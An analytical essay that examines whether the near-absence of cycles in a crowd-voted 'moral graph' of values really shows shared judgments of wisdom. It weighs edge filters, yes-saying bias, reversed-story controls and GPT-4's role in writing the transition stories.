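- The analyst must know beforehand which items might be involved in cycles.
- Those items must be a small fraction of the total, so that the others can show how large ordinary noise is.
- The number of compared triangles among the suspect items must keep growing as the graph grows.

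Even then the power is moderate. The authors planted four circular triads among six known items, in sets of 30 to 200 items. The test detected the inconsistency in 42% to 55% of runs when raters compared half of all pairs, and in 31% to 43% when they compared a third. The trial's arrows cover 2.8% of pairs. At that rate, the 15 pairs among six suspect values would have fewer than one arrow on average. Arrows clustered among the suspect values would help, but nobody named such values in advance.

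Unlike these sparse graphs, the moral graph has votes from several people on each pair, which might allow the main test instead of the sparse one. The remaining difficulty is that the theory covers answers on a continuous scale, such as points scored in a game, while raters of transition stories give yes-or-no answers. Singh and Davidov sketch a version for the Bradley-Terry model and report that it worked in preliminary experiments, but they don't consider it fully satisfactory and leave better tests for yes-or-no data as an open problem.

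Their own application shows what dense data can reveal. They tested nine seasons of the National Basketball Association, whose 30 teams all play each other, and rejected a single scale of team strength in every season, though only narrowly in one. In 2023–24, 12 of the 30 teams were involved in circular results, by a liberal criterion that counts tied records as part of a cycle. Yet some teams are clearly better than others. With enough comparisons, circular results are common even when a real shared quality explains much of what happens. It would be surprising if judgments about wisdom really had fewer cycles than basketball results, and the small number of comparisons is an obvious possible reason why they seem to.

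### A warning from essay marking

Educational assessment has already had trouble with results that were orderly partly because of which pairs were compared. In *comparative judgement*, examiners look at two essays at a time and say which is better, instead of marking each one, and a statistical model turns their answers into a scale. In the adaptive version, software uses the answers so far to choose the next pairs. It typically pairs essays that seem similar in quality, so that each judgment provides more information.

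Adaptive comparative judgement seemed to work very well. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays. The paper reported a reliability of 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, which is very high for essays.

Bramley's *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* (2015) used simulations to show that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the usual reliability statistic, which can exceed 0.8 even for random data, where there is nothing to agree about. This may happen because an essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck then meets other early winners. It rarely meets the weak essays that might have exposed the mistake, so the model counts early luck as a real difference in quality.

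Later work supports the concern. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), adaptive schedules can dramatically increase the bias in estimated quality, and the usual statistical corrections don't deal with it. Because of the inflated figures, the company Digital Assess made its scheduling less adaptive, and No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

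The parallel with the moral graph is only partial. The trial's software chose pairs by theme and, as far as the paper describes, did not match values by their results in earlier votes, so there is no particular reason to think this form of inflation affected the graph. Bramley's method applies better than his result does. He ran random answers through the same procedure and examined the results, which is what the shuffling control would do for the moral graph.

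*Comparative judgement as a research tool*, by Kinnear, Jones and Davies, lists two widely used reliability estimates: the scale separation statistic that Bramley criticised, and split-halves reliability. To estimate split-halves reliability, researchers randomly divide the judges into two groups, build a scale from each group's answers, and check how closely the scales match. Researchers could do something similar with the moral graph's data by building one set of arrows from half of the participants and another from the other half. The share of arrows pointing the same way in both sets would be a direct measure of agreement, even in a graph with no cycles, where counting cycles is useless. With at most 15 judgments per arrow on average, each half would be small and the result noisy, but the test would use all 100 arrows instead of only the few that lie in a triangle.

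## Rules that discard contested edges before cycles are counted

The software doesn't draw an arrow between two values if the raters were too divided on them. Cycles are especially likely to run through such pairs, because a close vote can easily go the wrong way. The graph might therefore have few cycles because the software left out the arrows that would have formed them.

### What a pair has to pass

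The Meaning Alignment Institute describes the checks in a footnote to its October 2023 report. The footnote promises three checks but explains only two, on direction and on entropy. The missing one is probably a minimum number of votes, since the main text mentions potential edges with "enough voter data". That gives this order:

1. Enough people have voted on the pair.
2. No "substantial minority" thinks the arrow should point the other way.
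3. The answers have low entropy, meaning that they aren't spread too widely over the four possible answers.

The report gives no number for any of these thresholds and refers readers to the code.

Entropy is a standard measure of spread. If pᵢ is the share of raters who gave answer i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With four possible answers, H runs from 0 bits, when everyone gives the same answer, to 2 bits, when all four are equally common. Here are some ways in which eight raters could answer:

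| Increase in wisdom | Decrease | Unrelated | Unsure | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The 4–4 split shows why the software needs a separate test for direction. Those raters disagree about direction, yet their answers have lower entropy than those in the row below, where only one rater chose the opposite direction.

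The entropy test mostly catches a milder problem, where few raters would reverse the arrow but many are unsure or see no connection between the values. If raters share a scale of wisdom, such pairs are probably near-ties, and near-ties produce most of the wrong arrows.

### A strict direction test makes some cycles impossible

Suppose each rater ranks three values, A, B and C, in a consistent order, but different raters have different orders. No rater can then accept all three arrows in the cycle A→B→C→A, so each opposes at least one. The shares of raters opposing each arrow therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one arrow has a third or more of the raters against it.

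If the institute counts a third as a "substantial minority", the software has to drop that arrow, and the cycle disappears. This would happen even if the population consisted of three camps with completely different ideas of wisdom. For a cycle of four arrows, the fraction is a quarter, by the same argument. In the trial, a different small group of people judged each pair, so an occasional cycle could still remain by chance.

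The direction test also interferes with the plan to use cycles as a sign of group conflict. When two groups disagree about which of two values is wiser, they split the vote on that pair, and the test removes it before cycles are counted. The number of pairs removed this way is therefore a more direct measure of group conflict than the number of cycles.

### The rule against loops

In the limitations section of the October report, the institute adds that it makes no edges where there would be loops. Suppose the software applied this rule while building the graph, starting with the clearest votes, and the raters of the parenting values had voted

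- 12–3 that curiosity is wiser than discipline,
- 11–4 that a healthy family environment is wiser than curiosity, and
- 9–6 that discipline is wiser than a healthy family environment.

The software would draw the first two arrows and leave out the third because it would close a loop. The finished graph would run in order from discipline to family and would not show that nine of fifteen people had voted against that order.

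If such a rule is applied before cycles are counted, the count is zero whatever the raters answered. Knowing that the rule removed only a few arrows would not help much. Coin flips on an evenly spread graph of this size produce an average of about 1.4 cycles of three to five arrows, so deleting one or two arrows would often make random answers look perfectly orderly.

The published count probably avoids this problem. Klingefjord and colleagues found one cycle and ignored its edges only when they aggregated the graph, so they must have counted it before then. They don't say whether they counted before or after the tests for direction and entropy. Their code is in OpenAI's (2023) public repository of work by the ten teams it funded. It should show the order of these steps, unless Klingefjord and colleagues counted cycles in a separate analysis.

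### Two accounts of one trial

The two publications differ on nearly every number that matters here.

| | Meaning Alignment Institute, October 2023 | Klingefjord and colleagues, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 71 potential edges with enough votes | 100 edges in the finished graph |
| Condition for an arrow | Most raters agree, few want the opposite direction, entropy is low | A majority agrees |
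| What was left out | 2 edges, because raters disagreed on direction | Unresolved conflicts, "about 4% of the time" |
| Cycles | No edges where there would be loops | One small cycle, ignored in aggregation |

Two of 71 edges is 2.8%, close to 4% but not the same. If the 4% refers to pairs and 100 remained, about four were left out. The paper gives no denominator, so the 4% could also refer to contexts or something else.

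The rise from 71 edges to 100 is harder to explain. The paper may count a pair of values as two edges when arrows connect them in two contexts. The formal definition doesn't settle this, because it describes an edge as one user's judgment, while a figure caption requires a majority. The 100 edges can hardly be single judgments, since 500 people with three stories each would have produced far more.

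The institute describes the two edges it removed as "bidirectional", but it is unclear from either publication whether this means one arrow each way between the same two values or two separate pairs. Both readings are equally plausible. If the arrows join the same two values, they form a cycle of length two, which could be the paper's "one small cycle". The graph would then have had no cycle of three or more arrows.

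### How many cycles the filters could have hidden

The obvious reply on the authors' behalf is that they removed very little. I think this reply mostly works for the direction test.

Suppose we put the two contested edges back into an acyclic graph. If a chain of arrows already leads from A to B, restoring an arrow from B to A closes a cycle, but restoring one from A to B doesn't. An acyclic graph can't have chains both ways, so at least one direction creates no cycle. With a nearly even vote, each restored edge would create a cycle at most about half the time. One edge could close several overlapping cycles at once, but discarding two edges is unlikely to have hidden a large number.

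Even a few hidden cycles would matter, though, because the published count is so low. In the most favourable layout considered earlier, with 17 tight groups of values, finding at most one cyclic triangle favoured a shared scale over coin flips by about 100 to 1. If the direction test had excluded two more from the count, the observation would become "at most three" and the ratio would fall to about 13 to 1.

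The reply is weaker for the entropy test, because the institute doesn't say how many edges that test removed. The count of two includes only edges eliminated for "contention about which value was wiser". Pairs with too few votes are also missing from the 71.

A strict filter can greatly change the share of triangles that are cyclic. Suppose 15 raters have only a weak sense of which value is wiser, and each picks the right direction 60% of the time. Without a filter, the majority would be wrong for 21% of pairs, and by the equal-errors formula from earlier, about 17 out of 100 compared triangles would be cyclic.

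Suppose the software keeps only pairs with at least ten votes on one side. That leaves 44% of the pairs, and their error rate falls to 8%. All three pairs survive in only about 8 of the 100 triangles, and the expected number of cyclic triangles drops from 17 to 0.6. Most of that drop comes from losing triangles, and the rest from more accurate arrows.

The direction test can't have had an effect this large if it removed only 2 of 71 edges. Nobody outside the project can tell whether the entropy test did without knowing how many edges it removed. Klingefjord and colleagues use the paper's 4% figure for conflicts that no balancing value could resolve. The figure would be reassuring if it covered every filter, but it doesn't obviously include pairs where raters were merely unsure.

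### Random answers are already ruled out

The figure of 2 out of 71 also makes purely random answers very implausible, without any need to count cycles.

If 15 voters each flipped a coin to choose between the two directions, a given direction would get ten or more votes about 15% of the time, so one direction or the other would do so about 30% of the time. The remaining 70% of pairs, about 50 of the 71, would split 8–7 or 9–6.

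The institute found two contested edges. We don't know how large a minority it considered substantial, but even if only an 8–7 split counted as contested, coin flips would have produced about 28 such pairs, and the chance of two or fewer is less than one in a trillion. Close splits would be even more common with fewer voters per pair.

This argument depends on the October figures. The paper's majority rule alone would not support it, because 1,500 judgments could supply five votes for each of 300 pairs. Coin flips would then give a majority for the story's direction in about 150 pairs, more than the number of arrows in the graph.

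So agreement on single edges is much stronger evidence against random answering than the cycle count, whose likelihood ratio could be close to 1. It is also a more natural measure, since every edge contributes to it, including those in no cycle.

### Why agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias

With 15 voters, chance typically moves the share of votes for an arrow by about 13 percentage points, and with 1,500 voters by only 1.3. But if all voters lean towards the same wrong answer, adding more voters measures that bias more precisely without reducing it.

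Suppose that raters respond to how warmly a card is worded, so that each has an 80% chance of calling a story's move to the warmer card an increase in wisdom, whatever the two values are. Ten or more of 15 raters would then agree on 94% of such pairs. The majorities would form very few cycles, as they would for any quality that raters share.

The filters would even make such a bias more prominent. If it affected half of the pairs, and raters chose at random on the other half, a rule requiring ten votes on one side would keep 94% of the biased pairs and 30% of the random ones. About three quarters of the remaining arrows would then come from the bias.

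Warm wording is only one possible explanation, and no particular evidence supports it. Raters may also have agreed with whatever the story suggested, which would explain why so few voted for the opposite direction. In either case, the low number of contested edges shows that something led raters to answer the same way, but it can't show that they were judging wisdom.

### Counting cycles at several thresholds

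The best way to check how the filters affect the cycle count would be to publish every compared pair, including those that never became arrows, with its context and the number of raters who gave each answer. Anyone could then count cycles under different rules. A reasonable start would be to include every pair with at least a bare majority, then repeat the count with minimum majorities of 60%, two-thirds and 80%. They could vary the entropy test and the minimum number of votes separately.

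If the graph still had only one or two cycles with all the filters off, the filters could not plausibly explain its order. If the count rose from one to ten, much of the order would have come from the filters. Each count needs its own comparison with shuffled votes, because looser rules also bring in more triangles that could be cycles.

The strength of the votes in each cycle would help explain it. Cycles that depend on 8–7 splits are probably noise. Three camps of raters, each ranking the values consistently but in a different order, could produce a cycle in which every arrow has up to two-thirds of the vote. If all three arrows had 80%, with enough voters to rule out chance, consistent rankings couldn't explain the cycle. The raters more likely changed their standard from one pair to the next, perhaps because they found the story for each arrow persuasive.

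This check needs no new participants if the institute's data export includes the votes on discarded pairs. If the export contains only the finished edges, the institute would have to release the raw votes too.

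## One-way questions and the tendency to say yes

Each vote concerns a move in one direction, so even a full release of the votes wouldn't show how the same raters would have judged the reverse. Raters who read about a parent moving from discipline to curiosity said only whether that parent had become wiser. If many of them would also have said yes to a parent moving from curiosity to discipline, the direction of the arrow depends on which story they happened to read.

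### What a one-way question leaves out

The question "Which of these two values is wiser?" has two answers that are equally easy to give. A rater with no opinion might pick the value listed first, but researchers can shuffle the order so that such choices cancel out. The question "Did this person become wiser?" is different because saying yes agrees with what the question suggests. A rater with no opinion who says yes adds a vote for the arrow, and nothing in the design cancels that vote.

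A "no" is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the narrator became less wise, merely started caring about something else, or didn't change much. The four kinds of vote in the October 2023 report separate these meanings better than the paper's yes, no and not sure. But it is still easier for a rater to go along with the story and vote "increase" than to contradict it and vote "decrease".

The Meaning Alignment Institute asked this way because it wanted judgments about wisdom, not votes for the value people liked more. A story lets raters check whether the narrator really no longer needs the old value, which a bare choice between "discipline" and "curiosity" would not. However, this is an argument for using stories, and the institute could have told one in each direction.

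### How yes-saying becomes an arrow

*Yes-saying* is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Survey researchers call it acquiescence. In a simple model, a share *a* of raters says yes to any story, and the others judge the move on its merits and endorse it with probability *q*. Then

P(yes) = a + (1 − a)q

Suppose that 30% of raters say yes regardless of the question (a = 0.3) and 40% of the rest endorse the proposed move on its merits (q = 0.4). The move gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58% of the vote. If everyone who rejected it on the merits would endorse the reverse, then q is 0.6 for the reversed story, which gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. Both moves pass a majority rule and together form a cycle of two values, but someone who asks only about the first sees a single arrow. That arrow points the wrong way, since 60% of the raters who thought about the move disagreed with it.

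In general, both directions get a majority when q lies between (1 − 2a)/(2(1 − a)) and 1/(2(1 − a)). The table shows this range for several values of a. Its last column gives the share of arrows that would also pass in reverse, which is 2a if support for the proposed moves is spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

| Raters who always say yes (a) | Support among the others at which both directions pass | Arrows that would also pass in reverse |
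| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 47% to 53% | 10% |
| 15% | 41% to 59% | 30% |
| 30% | 29% to 71% | 60% |
| 50% | any | 100% |

Half of the arrows in the last column would go against the raters who judged on the merits. The assumption of evenly spread support is probably too pessimistic for the trial, because the moves GPT-4 proposed were meant to be improvements, and the tests for direction and entropy would have removed some of the closest cases.

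Yes-saying makes the arrows follow the proposed directions, so the graph comes out orderly if the proposals were orderly. It doesn't remove longer cycles by itself. If everybody said yes and the software proposed directions at random, a quarter of compared triangles would be cyclic, just as with coin flips.

Asking both ways would also create many more chances to find a cycle. With a story in each direction, every pair becomes a possible cycle of two, and the number of independent loops in a connected graph rises from 16 to 200 − 85 + 1 = 116.

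The institute may have already asked about some pairs both ways, including the two "bidirectional" edges it removed. If raters endorsed those moves in both directions, that is what yes-saying would produce. The number of pairs with stories in both directions would then matter a great deal, because two out of 71 would be reassuring but two out of three would not.

### How common yes-saying is

Saris and colleagues (2005) count more than a hundred studies of yes-saying in questions that ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. Some of the best recent measurements come from experiments on political rumours, where researchers randomly gave people either a claim or its negation, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" or "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". If people respond only to the content, the share who accept the claim should equal the share who reject its negation.

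The shares often differ. Hill and Roberts (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, report that yes-saying inflated estimates of such beliefs in the United States and China by up to 50%. This publication corrects their 2023 article. The survey company had coded 14 respondents' missing education as −3105, and fixing this reversed one of the secondary findings, so that yes-saying now seemed most common among the more educated. The main result didn't change.

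Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, had found the error, and they ran the experiment again in August 2025 to make sense of the odd result about education. They used 2,193 people from the original survey platform and 3,036 from a higher-quality panel. The gap between the two wordings was

- 14.7 percentage points in the original data,
- 11.7 points in the new sample from the same platform, and
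- 4.9 points in the better panel, where the link with education disappeared.

Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive and fraudulent respondents had produced the link with education, and that attention checks don't fully solve the problem.

In the model, each of these gaps equals a, because a yes-sayer accepts both versions and so counts as a believer in one group and a disbeliever in the other, while everyone else gives the same verdict either way. The measured values of a therefore run from about 5% to 15%, well below the 30% in the worked example. According to the table, between about a tenth and a third of arrows would still pass in reverse at these values, but only where the other raters were closely divided. Yes-saying of this size can't turn a move that most people find silly into an arrow.

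It is hard to know whether the trial would fall in this range, let alone where. Its participants came from Prolific, which Cruz and colleagues didn't test. In their better panel, the wording mattered most when "Not sure" was an option, as it was for the transition stories. The effect also differed greatly between questions, which averages don't show. On a rumour about pets being eaten in Springfield, Ohio, the gap was nearly 25 points among people on the original platform who said they had a postgraduate degree, but the better panel had no significant gap at any level of education. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026), which covers 160 tests, also finds that the size of the bias varies across samples and across the attitudes measured.

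The evidence closest in subject matter suggests a lower figure. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* tested a representative sample of 285 Americans and several language models on 22 realistic moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models' answers, but not the human participants', depended on whether "yes" or "no" stood for a given action. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) also describes the bias on moral dilemmas as absent in humans.

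This counts in the paper's favour, since it suggests that people don't say yes indiscriminately to moral questions. But in a dilemma, people choose between two courses of action that each have something against them, whereas in a transition story, they read about a stranger's change of heart that the stranger already considers an improvement, and little seems to depend on their answer. Nobody appears to have measured the rate of yes-saying on questions of that kind, so 0% and 15% both seem possible.

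### When people assume that change is improvement

A rater who never says yes out of habit may still expect people to get wiser over time. In *The Improvement Default*, Hillman, Antoun and Hauser (2023) argue that people assume improvement when they have no information about how something changed. They suggest this comes from the many popular stories in which a protagonist struggles and then succeeds.

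In their first study, 192 Americans rated changes over obscure historical periods on a scale from 1 (greatly declined) to 7 (greatly improved), with 4 meaning no change. One question was about the happiness of Romans between the years 210 and 410. Every period was one of decline, but the average rating without further information was 4.46. When the question included a hint, such as "the decline and sacking of Rome", the average fell to 3.82.

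Those participants might just have preferred high numbers, so Hillman and colleagues repeated the study with the scale reversed and a $50 bonus for the most accurate participant. Converted back so that high numbers again meant improvement, the averages were 4.53 without hints and 3.71 with them. In another study, participants who put a stranger's experiences in order tended to produce a trend of improvement.

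The last result matters for transition stories because much of the other research is about how people see themselves. According to *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, people tend to believe that they have improved, and the most widely accepted explanation is that this belief protects their self-regard. That motive shouldn't apply to a fictional narrator. Molouki and Bartels (2017) suggest that people may expect more improvement in themselves than in others. The study of strangers' experiences suggests that some of the expectation remains even when the rater's self-image isn't involved.

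None of these experiments asked whether someone who changed values had become wiser, so applying them to the moral graph is an extrapolation. It could fail for at least two reasons. The effect is modest, about half a point on a seven-point scale. It also depends on people knowing little, whereas raters of transition stories have the story, both cards and perhaps experience as a parent. However, the information that removed the effect in the experiments was about decline, and the story about discipline and curiosity contains no sign of decline. Its narrator is exhausted at the beginning and enthusiastic at the end.

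In the model, people who presume that a change is for the better have the same effect as yes-sayers, since they endorse the move in either direction. If 15% of raters say yes to anything and another 15% presume improvement, together they make up the 30% in the worked example. The first figure is at the top of the measured range, but the second is an assumption, because a rating on a seven-point scale doesn't translate into a share of yes votes.

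### The moves that raters declined

One reply is that raters turned some moves down. In the parenting case, Klingefjord and colleagues found that participants ranked neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment above the other. If raters accepted the move from discipline to curiosity but declined the one from curiosity to family, they were paying attention to the content.

This reply rules out the extreme version of the objection. If half of the raters said yes to everything, almost every move would pass. But it doesn't rule out the worked example, because with a at 0.3, a move still fails whenever fewer than 29% of the other raters endorse it. A crowd with many yes-sayers can therefore reject many bad moves. The paper also doesn't give the votes for the curiosity and family pair. Raters may have read a story about that move and said no, or the software may never have written one, so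 that raters were never asked about it.

The overall yes rate across all stories would be of limited help. It can't be lower than a, because yes-sayers alone contribute that much. A rate below 30% would by itself rule out the worked example. But the overall rate could hardly rule out the 5% to 15% from the survey experiments, because every arrow requires yes votes. If each of the 100 arrows had just five votes, three of them yes, those 300 yes votes would make up 20% of the 1,500 possible judgments.

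The overall yes rate would be much more informative if the software had chosen each direction at random. Unbiased raters would then say yes about half the time, or less if some found the values unrelated. If a share a of raters said yes to everything, the rate would be (1 + a)/2, or 65% when a is 0.3. A rate of 50% or below would therefore be reassuring. But the directions were GPT-4's proposed improvements, so even a high rate is ambiguous. An 80% yes rate could come from careful raters who like most of the proposals, or from a crowd in which 60% say yes to anything and the rest are evenly split.

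For the same reason, Klingefjord and colleagues' claim that participants "overwhelmingly converge on the directionality of these transitions" is weak evidence of a shared idea of wisdom. Raters who saw a move in only one direction could converge on that direction just by saying yes.

The yes rate on *rejected* moves would be a better figure to publish, since yes-sayers would have endorsed those too. If ten rejected stories had 15 votes each and only 10% of those votes were yes, a could not be much higher than 10%. A single story would not be enough evidence. If a were 30%, a story with 15 votes would get at most one yes about 3.5% of the time even if all the other raters rejected it, so among many stories one or two might do so by luck.

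Each participant judged three stories, so the existing data allow another check. Suppose 72% of all answers were yes. If raters didn't differ in their readiness to agree, about 187 of the 500 would say yes to all three stories. If 30% of raters always said yes and the others endorsed 60% of moves, about 226 would. An excess of that size would be visible in the data, but it could also have another cause. The software matched stories to each participant's own value, so some people may have got three attractive stories and others three poor ones.

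### Telling the story backwards

The most direct test would be a *reversed-story control*:

1. For each pair of values, write one story that goes from A to B and another that goes from B to A, using the same prompts and the same context.
2. Show each rater one of the two, chosen at random.
3. Ask the same question with the same answers.
4. Compare the share of yes votes for the two stories.

F is the yes rate for the original story, R is the yes rate for the reversed one, and a is the share of yes-sayers. If everyone who judges on the merits endorses exactly one direction, the model gives F + R = 1 + a, so a = F + R − 1. In the worked example, a = 0.58 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.3. Raters who consider the values unrelated reject both stories and lower the sum, so in practice the formula gives a minimum for a.

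| Yes, original story | Yes, reversed story | What it would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20% | Raters respond to the direction of the move, and the arrow stands |
| 58% | 72% | The published arrow points the wrong way |
| 75% | 75% | Raters endorse the move whichever way it goes, so the pair has no order |
| 20% | 20% | Raters see two parallel concerns, and at most 20% are yes-sayers |

If most pairs looked like the first row, the tendency to say yes would no longer be a serious explanation for the graph. Raters would be responding to some quality of the values, though that quality might not be wisdom.

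The third row would need careful interpretation, because both stories could describe real gains in wisdom. A rigid parent who discovers curiosity may become wiser, and so may a scattered parent who discovers discipline. Raters who said yes to both could share an idea of wisdom as correcting one's own excess. Wisdom would then depend on where the narrator started, and an arrow from one value to the other would misrepresent what the raters thought.

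The control would not distinguish yes-sayers from people who presume improvement, since both groups would endorse both stories. Asking half of the raters whether the narrator became *less* wise would separate the groups, because yes-sayers would still say yes while people who presume improvement would say no. Huang makes a related point about language models. The word "no" is at once a verdict, a particular word and the last option printed, so researchers can't tell from a single wording which of these matters. They could separate these for human raters too, by shuffling the order of the answers and replacing "yes" and "no" with full sentences.

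None of this would require a larger trial than the first. With 30 pairs, two stories per pair and 25 votes per story, the control needs 1,500 judgments, which 500 people can supply by judging three stories each. The estimate of F + R pooled over all pairs would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, or somewhat more because each person answers three times. That is precise enough to distinguish 15% yes-saying from none, although results for single pairs would be noisy with only 25 votes per story.

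It may be simpler to drop the one-way question in future graphs. Cruz and colleagues recommend giving people an explicit choice between opposing claims. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, did this in 2020 by listing both versions of a belief and asking which was more likely to be true. People building a moral graph could show raters the two stories side by side and ask in which the narrator became wiser, with "both" and "neither" as further answers. Counting the "both" answers would be especially useful. Under the paper's definition, one person in one context can't hold that each value makes the other unnecessary, so a rater who chose "both" would probably be using "wiser" in some other sense.

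## Arrows and stories supplied by a language model

Even if raters saw both stories side by side, a language model would still have written them. In the trial, GPT-4 grouped the values, and its prompts determined which moves raters saw and how well each move was argued. If those moves mostly followed one ranking, the graph could have had almost no cycles because GPT-4 was consistent, whatever the 500 participants thought about wisdom.

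### How GPT-4 made the case for curiosity

Klingefjord and colleagues describe a chain of prompts that runs in the background while people take part:

1. GPT-4 groups values that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other.
2. For two values from a group, it names a meaningful thing that both are really about.
3. It states what the narrator now understands about the first value.
4. It goes through the first card's list and explains how each item changed.
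5. It turns all of this into a short story.

GPT-4 described discipline and curiosity as both being about achievement and personal growth, and clarified that curiosity can drive these more powerfully than discipline alone. It then revised the discipline card item by item. For instance, it added curious people as a source of inspiring examples and replaced strategies for instilling discipline with guiding someone towards their passions. Raters saw only the final story and the two cards.

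From the third step on, GPT-4 works with a direction that is already set. It has to describe what was clarified about discipline, but not what curiosity might lack, and in the published chain it never has to compare the story with its reverse. The paper doesn't explain how the software decides which value comes first. In the August 2023 plan, the Meaning Alignment Institute wrote that its software would look for values "that we think might be more comprehensive" than the participant's own, which suggests that the direction came from the designers' prompts.

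The last step also adds new evidence. In the story, discipline leaves the narrator "exhausted and uninspired", but no earlier step mentions exhaustion. This detail makes discipline look bad without explaining what it was for.

The same recipe works in the other direction. Here is a story about moving from curiosity to discipline, with the same shared good:

> I used to believe that curiosity was the key to success, and I dropped every project as soon as the next one looked more interesting. Then a friend who builds telescopes told me the best views had come after months of polishing the same mirror, so I began to practise for an hour every evening, whether I felt like it or not. I now see that I had wanted curiosity to help me grow and achieve something, and discipline finally did.

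Raters might have endorsed this story less often than the original, and only a control with reversed stories could settle that. But the story doesn't seem obviously less plausible. If a competent writer can justify either direction, a convincing story is little evidence about which value is wiser.

The Meaning Alignment Institute raised a version of this problem for future systems in October 2023. It wrote that if a superintelligent AI is to add arrows to a moral graph, it must not be able to produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. GPT-4 may already have been able to produce such reasoning for transitions as ordinary as this one.

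### Deleting arrows cannot create a cycle

Suppose GPT-4 ranks the values in each group and proposes only arrows from a lower value to a higher one. The proposals then contain no cycle, because a chain of arrows that returned to its start would have to go down the ranking somewhere.

Raters then accept some proposals and reject others. Rejecting a proposal removes an arrow, and removing arrows can't create a cycle. If the proposed arrows contained no cycles, the finished graph would have none either, even if raters chose at random, so a cycle count of zero would be no evidence about the raters.

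The first of the argument's two conditions is that votes can only delete arrows. A "no" vote blocks an arrow without creating the opposite one. A "decrease" vote could in principle reverse an arrow, but the Meaning Alignment Institute mentions only discarding contested arrows, even when most raters vote "decrease".

The second condition is that GPT-4 proposes only one direction for each pair. If raters saw stories in both directions for every pair, they would be choosing the direction themselves, and the argument would fail. The two "bidirectional" edges may mean that raters occasionally saw both directions, but the institute doesn't report how many pairs had stories both ways.

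The cycle in the published graph tells us something here. If votes could only delete arrows, that cycle must already have been among the proposals, so GPT-4's proposals did not follow one ranking perfectly. (Merging two cards after the vote could also have created a cycle, but according to the paper, the software wrote stories only for cards it had already merged.)

GPT-4 could produce such a graph even if it made some errors. In the most clustered layout considered earlier, with 28 compared triangles, a shared scale with 4% of arrows wrong was about 100 times as likely as coin flips to produce at most one cyclic triangle. That calculation doesn't depend on whose scale it is. If GPT-4's proposals break its own ranking 4% of the time, and raters accept or reject them without regard to direction, the graph is just as likely to have so few cycles. So the cycle count can favour a shared scale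 over coin flips by 100 to 1 without favouring the raters' scale over GPT-4's.

GPT-4 learned its ranking from human writing, so its consistency may well reflect an idea of wisdom that many people share. That would be a finding about the texts GPT-4 was trained on, and one could obtain it without recruiting participants. But Klingefjord and colleagues make a claim about what a representative sample of Americans judged.

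The few arrows that the institute and the paper describe all favour reflection over following something given. They run from discipline to curiosity, from following one's intuition to engaging with one's confusion, and from a list of viewpoints to critical thinking. In the branch about religion, the winning value is "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises the individual conscience. This pattern may come from GPT-4, from the participants' preferences, or from both, and four examples that the authors chose can't settle which.

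Comparing the number of cycles before and after the vote would help a lot. Suppose the proposals contained 20 separate cyclic triangles. If raters accepted 70% of all stories regardless of direction, each triangle would keep its three arrows with probability 0.7³, or 34%, and about seven would survive. The chance of at most one surviving would be about 0.3%, so a final count of one would be good evidence that raters were correcting GPT-4. If the proposals contained only three such triangles, the same raters would leave about one, which is what the trial found. Researchers could count the proposed cycles from the list of stories that the software wrote, without recruiting new participants.

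### Do language models rank values consistently?

Without that list, we can ask whether language models are consistent enough in general. The best-known evidence that they are comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented each pair in both orders, combined the answers, and sampled sets of three outcomes to measure how often the preferences formed a cycle. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest.

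If GPT-4 ranked values as consistently as that, its proposals would contain almost no cycles. But values in one group are much more alike than a kayak and an asteroid, and inconsistency is most likely where two options are close. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that when GPT-4-Turbo, a close relative of the trial's model, judged answers written by other models, its preferences generally became less transitive as those models got closer in quality. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse throughout.

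Other work on models as judges gives cycle rates to compare with the trial's. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates between 4.7% and 15.3% for three models that judged long answers to questions. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports 2% for one set of GPT-4o's judgments. It also finds that models were less transitive but more accurate when they reasoned step by step before answering.

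The table applies these rates to the layout with 28 compared triangles. It assumes that a model set the direction of every arrow and that raters' votes had nothing to do with direction.

| Source of the directions | Cyclic triangles | Expected among 28 | Chance of at most one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest models, preferences over outcomes (Mazeika and colleagues) | under 1% | under 0.3 | over 97% |
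| GPT-4o, one set of judgments | 2% | 0.6 | 89% |
| GPT-4o, long answers | 4.7% | 1.3 | 62% |
| Llama-4, long answers | 12.2% | 3.4 | 15% |
| Gemini-2.5, long answers | 15.3% | 4.3 | 7% |
| Coin flips | 25% | 7 | 0.7% |

The sources define their rates somewhat differently. *LFQA-HP-1M*, for instance, counts a triple as untestable if one answer wins both its comparisons, and leaving such triples out would raise the rate. Still, a generator as consistent as GPT-4o could easily have produced the published cycle count without any input from the raters. A generator like Gemini-2.5 probably would not have, unless the graph had fewer triangles.

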